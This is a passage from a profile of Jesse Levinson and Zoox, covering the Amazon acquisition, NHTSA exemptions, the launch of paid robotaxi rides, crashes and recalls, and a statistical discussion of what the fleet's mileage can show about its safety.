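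Carl Bass, a director who had run the software company Autodesk, became executive chairman while Zoox looked for a new chief executive. Levinson moved from chief technology officer to president. Kentley-Klay kept his board seat, according to Efrati's *CEO of Self-Driving Car Startup Zoox Is Out*. Axios found that many investors had always regarded Levinson as the company's technical star, while most credited Kentley-Klay with the design and with building the business. By 2021, Levinson was using the title of chief technology officer again.

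### A permit, a new chief executive and a lawsuit

In December 2018 Zoox became the first company California allowed to carry members of the public in self-driving cars. The permit required a safety driver and free rides, so it brought in no money and did not show that the software could drive without supervision.

Aicha Evans, previously chief strategy officer at the chipmaker Intel, took over as chief executive in early 2019. Zoox announced her appointment that January. She brought management experience from a large business, and neither founder had run a company of that size before.

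Two months later Tesla sued Zoox and several former Tesla employees who had gone to work there, alleging that they had taken trade secrets about warehousing and shipping. Zoox settled in April 2020 for an undisclosed sum and acknowledged that some of its recruits had Tesla documents when they joined. The case concerned the logistics department, not the driving software that Levinson oversaw.

### The sale to Amazon

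Zoox had to pay for a new vehicle, its software and a large staff but had no income from fares, and in early 2020 the pandemic began. Levinson later told GeekWire that the company's first concern had been to "secure our path forward". He said the sale to Amazon was "a little bit unexpected" and that he and his colleagues had not anticipated it six months earlier.

The two companies signed the agreement on 26 June 2020. Amazon said it wanted to help Zoox launch its planned ride service. Amazon might instead have wanted the technology for delivering parcels, and Levinson said he had feared that a big buyer would use Zoox for some other purpose. By his account, Amazon immediately saw the value of carrying passengers. He argued that another $5 billion or $10 billion hardly matters to a company worth some $1.7 trillion, so Amazon looks for the rare business that might be worth hundreds of billions.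 He was speaking as an executive of an Amazon subsidiary, on a podcast about Amazon, so he had good reason to speak well of it. But Amazon kept Zoox as a separate company with the same aim, which supports his account.

Press reports put the sale price at either just over $1.2 billion or $1.3 billion. These figures are about 62 and 59 per cent below the July 2018 valuation, respectively. Both are also below the $1.55 billion at which investors valued Zoox in 2016, when it had a few test cars and an open-air prototype.

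The fall was worst for the latest investors. If the $3.2 billion included their $500 million, they had bought a little under 16 per cent of the company. At $1.2 billion, that stake would have been worth about $190 million, ignoring any shares Zoox issued afterwards. They may have recovered more, because venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid before founders and employees receive anything.

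## What the road and regulatory record shows: Levinson as technology chief under Amazon

Levinson was still chief technology officer of Zoox in August 2026, six years after the sale to Amazon, when Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) quoted him from a tour of San Francisco in one of the company's vehicles. Aicha Evans remains chief executive and reports to Panos Panay, Amazon's senior vice-president for devices and services. Levinson presumably reports to Evans. Zoox keeps its own management but no longer has an independent board like the one that dismissed Kentley-Klay.

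In practice his job goes beyond technology. Over the past year he has told journalists when Zoox would start charging fares, how much it would spend and why it was acceptable for the company to be late. Evans is at least as prominent, and in September TIME profiled her alone in *Zoox’s Aicha Evans Is Reimagining Urban Mobility* (2026).

Outside Zoox, Levinson sits on the board of Veloz, the electric-vehicle organisation. His Grand Award from the 2000 science fair is still the honour best documented by the body that awarded it.

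### From the unveiling to paid rides

On 14 December 2020, Zoox unveiled its robotaxi, an electric vehicle with a top speed of 75 miles per hour. The public couldn't ride in it until almost five years later, partly because many US safety rules assume that a vehicle has a driver who needs mirrors, wipers and a brake pedal.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces these federal safety standards but does not approve new models in advance. Each manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Zoox certified its robotaxi in July 2022 without asking for an exemption, which is NHTSA's permission to operate or sell vehicles that do not meet particular standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry. Its December 2024 inspection report listed several apparent breaches, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road*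 (2025).

Zoox was already driving on public roads by then, with state permits. In 2023 California let it carry passengers around its Foster City headquarters at up to 35 miles per hour, and Nevada let it drive in Las Vegas. Fortune (2024) reported that the passengers were employees. But a state permit could not determine whether the vehicle met the federal standards.

In August 2025 both sides compromised, and Zoox abandoned the reading of the rules it had defended for three years. It agreed to remove every claim that its vehicles fully complied, and NHTSA closed the inquiry (Husch Blackwell, *NHTSA Grants First-Ever US Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet*, 2025). NHTSA also granted Zoox an exemption, announced on 6 August (TTNews, *NHTSA Exempts Amazon's Steering-Wheel-Free Zoox Robotaxi*).

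This exemption covered demonstrations only. In its letter of 4 August, NHTSA (2025) barred Zoox from charging fares and limited it to 50 vehicles at a time until it had filed a month of reports and discussed them with officials. The vehicles could use only roads with speed limits of up to 25 miles per hour in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City and 45 around Las Vegas. They could not operate in heavy rain, fog or smoke. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty, ready to stop any of them. Zoox had one working day to report a crash or an injury, and it had to send NHTSA each vehicle's mileage every month.

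Zoox began offering free public rides in Las Vegas on 10 September 2025, between selected stops on the Strip. It had about 50 vehicles in Las Vegas and San Francisco, most of them in Las Vegas, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025). Free rides followed in San Francisco on 18 November, with a waiting list. Charging fares there would require federal permission and, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s Zoox Robotaxis Hit San Francisco Streets*, approval from California's utilities commission.

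Zoox needed a second kind of exemption to charge passengers. It applied for relief from parts of eight standards, and in March NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments. Cyclists, disability groups and road safety organisations wrote in support, while transport unions objected, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

NHTSA announced its approval on 30 July. In the formal notice, NHTSA (2026) lists the eight standards, which cover areas including wipers, lights, brakes, window glass and occupant protection in a crash. The exemption lasts until 31 July 2028 and allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* also announced a rule change that made vehicles built before the exemption eligible. Without that change,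 Zoox might have needed a new fleet before it could charge for rides.

NHTSA based its approval on a finding that the robotaxi is as safe overall as a vehicle that meets every standard. The agency can expand the approval in stages as the technology improves, and it can also suspend or revoke it. Zoox must be able to stop the whole fleet on NHTSA's order if there is an imminent danger, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a guide to the decision by the law firm Baker Donelson.

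Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026 and added the city's airport in September. From 16 November, passengers in Las Vegas could also book its vehicles through Uber. This was a small departure from the founders' plan to run the whole service themselves, though Zoox still owns and operates the vehicles.

For now, production limits the fleet far more than the law does. By August Zoox had built a little over 100 robotaxis, though it hopes eventually to make 10,000 a year. In June it introduced a version meant for large-scale production. In *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car*, Moon (2026) judged it only slightly less toy-like than the old one.

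Each vehicle also drives fewer miles than the founders intended. Levinson told Fortune (2025) in early December 2025 that Zoox had just passed a million driverless miles, and by early August 2026 the total was above three million. If the fleet had 50 to 100 vehicles during those eight months, each was covering about 30,000 to 60,000 miles a year. Kentley-Klay had expected 100,000 to 130,000. But a free service in a few districts was unlikely to reach that, so the first full year of paid rides will be a fairer test.

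### Crashes and recalls

In 2024, two motorcyclists were injured in separate crashes when they ran into the back of Zoox test vehicles that had reportedly braked without warning. NHTSA opened an investigation that May, and Zoox later issued a software recall. In a software recall, the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and installs corrected software on every affected vehicle.

Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reported that sudden stops and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox vehicles had injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work. Such injuries can happen without a collision, so a list of crashes could miss them.

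Three crashes followed in the spring of 2025, before the public service opened. A Zoox vehicle collided with an electric bicycle on 4 April, another with a car on 8 April and a third with an electric scooter on 8 May. Zoox recalled its software after the second crash and again after the third. On 17 January 2026 a robotaxi in San Francisco hit a car door as the driver was opening it, and the driver was injured. Zoox said the robotaxi identified the door but could not avoid it. If that is right, it is still unclear whether a careful human driver would have left more room beside a parked car. The San Francisco police opened an investigation.

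Zoox recalled all 105 robotaxis in July 2026 for a different reason. One had failed to detect heavy smoke and had driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas, as Popa reports. Under the 2025 exemption, the vehicles were not supposed to operate in heavy smoke, but that rule works only if the vehicle or its remote assistant notices the smoke. NHTSA approved the commercial exemption about a week after the recall. Evans responded to the incident by saying that self-driving vehicles need regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*).

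By 17 August 2026, NHTSA had logged 156 accidents involving Zoox vehicles in self-driving mode. Dividing the purpose-built robotaxi's three million miles by 156 gives about one accident every 19,000 miles, but that figure means very little because the count appears to include adapted test cars as well. The count also includes both scrapes and serious crashes, regardless of fault.

There is no good figure for human drivers to compare it with either, because people don't report many of their minor collisions. A useful comparison would look at one type of crash, such as those that cause an injury, per mile on similar roads. NHTSA is better placed than outsiders to do this, because Zoox has had to send the agency mileage for each vehicle.

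### Levinson's approach to safety

In his June 2025 conversation with Maya Ajmera, Levinson argued for measuring the surroundings directly in three dimensions and for having explicit collision-avoidance rules alongside learned software. Both reduce reliance on what a neural network has learned from examples. A network that estimates distance from a camera image may get it wrong when an object is unlike anything in its training data, whereas lidar measures the distance directly, whatever the object is. Similarly, an explicit rule can keep the car out of an occupied space without the software first identifying what is there.

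Zoox's vehicles have a similar safeguard, a separate collision checker with its own perception software that can veto a path the main system has planned. This should help when the main system overlooks or misjudges something solid. It might not have helped at the fire, because a road full of smoke may contain nothing to hit. The software needed to identify the scene as one the robotaxi should not be in, which depends more on understanding the scene than on measuring it.

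In August 2026 Zoox published the method behind its claim to be safer than human drivers. Zoox estimates how many miles its vehicles will cover for each collision, injury and death, adding up the risks from the software, the vehicle and the staff who run the fleet. Before any change that affects safety, it checks that the new estimate still meets a target based on national crash data, weighted to match the roads its robotaxis use. Zoox bases the estimates partly on simulations that search for the conditions most likely to cause a crash, then adjusts the results for how often its fleet meets those conditions.

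This is a sensible way to look for dangers before they injure anybody. But Zoox did not publish the target or its current estimate, so outsiders can examine the reasoning but can't check the conclusion. When the San Francisco service launched, ConsumerAffairs' *Zoox opens San Francisco robotaxi service* criticized Zoox for being less open than Waymo, and the August document addresses only part of that criticism.

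### Whether it helps to arrive late

By December 2026 Levinson was arguing that leading the robotaxi race is not necessarily an advantage. The Chinese summary on CFi.CN paraphrases his reasoning. To make a profit, a company needs thousands of vehicles. The more miles they drive, the more likely accidents become, and these can damage public trust or lead to stricter regulation. A company that expands later can learn from the leader's problems.

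His example was Waymo, which had trouble with motorway construction zones. The company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), but the software update did not fully solve the problem. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the situation "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned Waymo from the state's motorways, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). Waymo then paused its driverless motorway rides nationwide.

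The case supports Levinson in one respect. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's safety claim alongside the ban. A good average safety record did not protect Waymo once regulators had found a specific fault that it had failed to fix. Similarly, General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, reached San Francisco before Zoox but left after its licence was suspended.

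Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by August, about 70 times as many as Zoox. At the same crash rate, Waymo would have about 70 times as many crashes as Zoox, and probably far more bad publicity.

But a small fleet limits the evidence about its safety as well as the harm it can do. If the true rate of deaths is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so after n miles without a death, 3/n is a reasonable upper limit for the rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

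None of the known Zoox crashes was fatal. If there have been no deaths in three million miles, the upper limit on the death rate is one per million miles, or 100 per 100 million. The US rate is a little over one per 100 million, so Zoox's record cannot rule out a death rate more than 80 times the national one. The true rate is very unlikely to be that high, but three million miles is far too few to measure it. Even a fleet ten times as dangerous as average American driving would have about a 70 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death.

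Zoox would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to bring the upper limit on its death rate down to the national rate. Even Waymo's 220 million miles would fall slightly short. Comparing more common events takes fewer miles. Americans have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have about six in three million miles. Zoox's mileage could therefore support a rough comparison of ordinary crashes if the company published figures comparable to those for human drivers.

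Zoox can learn from Waymo's difficulties which situations to test, but not how its own software will behave in them. Nobody outside Zoox could have discovered that its vehicles would drive into smoke. Waymo's crashes may also reduce trust in Zoox, since a passenger who has read about a bad one could easily become wary of every robotaxi. Waymo has kept most of its business. It was giving about 500,000 rides a week in August, while Zoox had carried nearly a million people in total. In December Zoox had fewer than 100 vehicles in service across six markets.

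Although Zoox is late in some respects, it was the first company to get a commercial exemption for a driverless car, and NHTSA intends its oversight to "evolve as Zoox's technology advances". A writer for Reason worried that this could let Zoox shape the rules that later applicants will have to follow.

### Forecasts and dates

Zoox originally planned to start a service in 2020. That March, Levinson and Evans appeared on an episode of the podcast Recode Decode titled "Self-driving taxis will be here in 2021". The title may be the programme's wording rather than theirs, but Zoox's first public rides came four years after 2021. By July 2024 Evans was playing down the importance of being first, telling Fortune that in technology it "has been good. And sometimes it hasn't". This argument for patience predates Waymo's motorway ban, and it suits a company that has missed its dates. The argument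 may still be right, but Zoox adopted the slower pace at least partly because it had no choice.

Levinson's more recent forecasts have been more accurate. Fortune (2025) reported in December that he expected Zoox to start charging fares in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in San Francisco later that year. Fares in Las Vegas started several months late, but the timing was not entirely in his control because Zoox could not charge until NHTSA had ruled.

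He has been more cautious about money, saying in the same month that revenue large enough to matter to Amazon was at least several years away. In August 2026 he told Axios that Zoox would spend "double-digit billions" to expand, and that Amazon understood the project would need more time and capital than Zoox had projected. Amazon did not respond when Axios asked about his remarks.

The schedule for paid rides in San Francisco has slipped further. Zoox plans to add many more vehicles there over the next few months, but it now expects to start charging riders between early and mid-2027.
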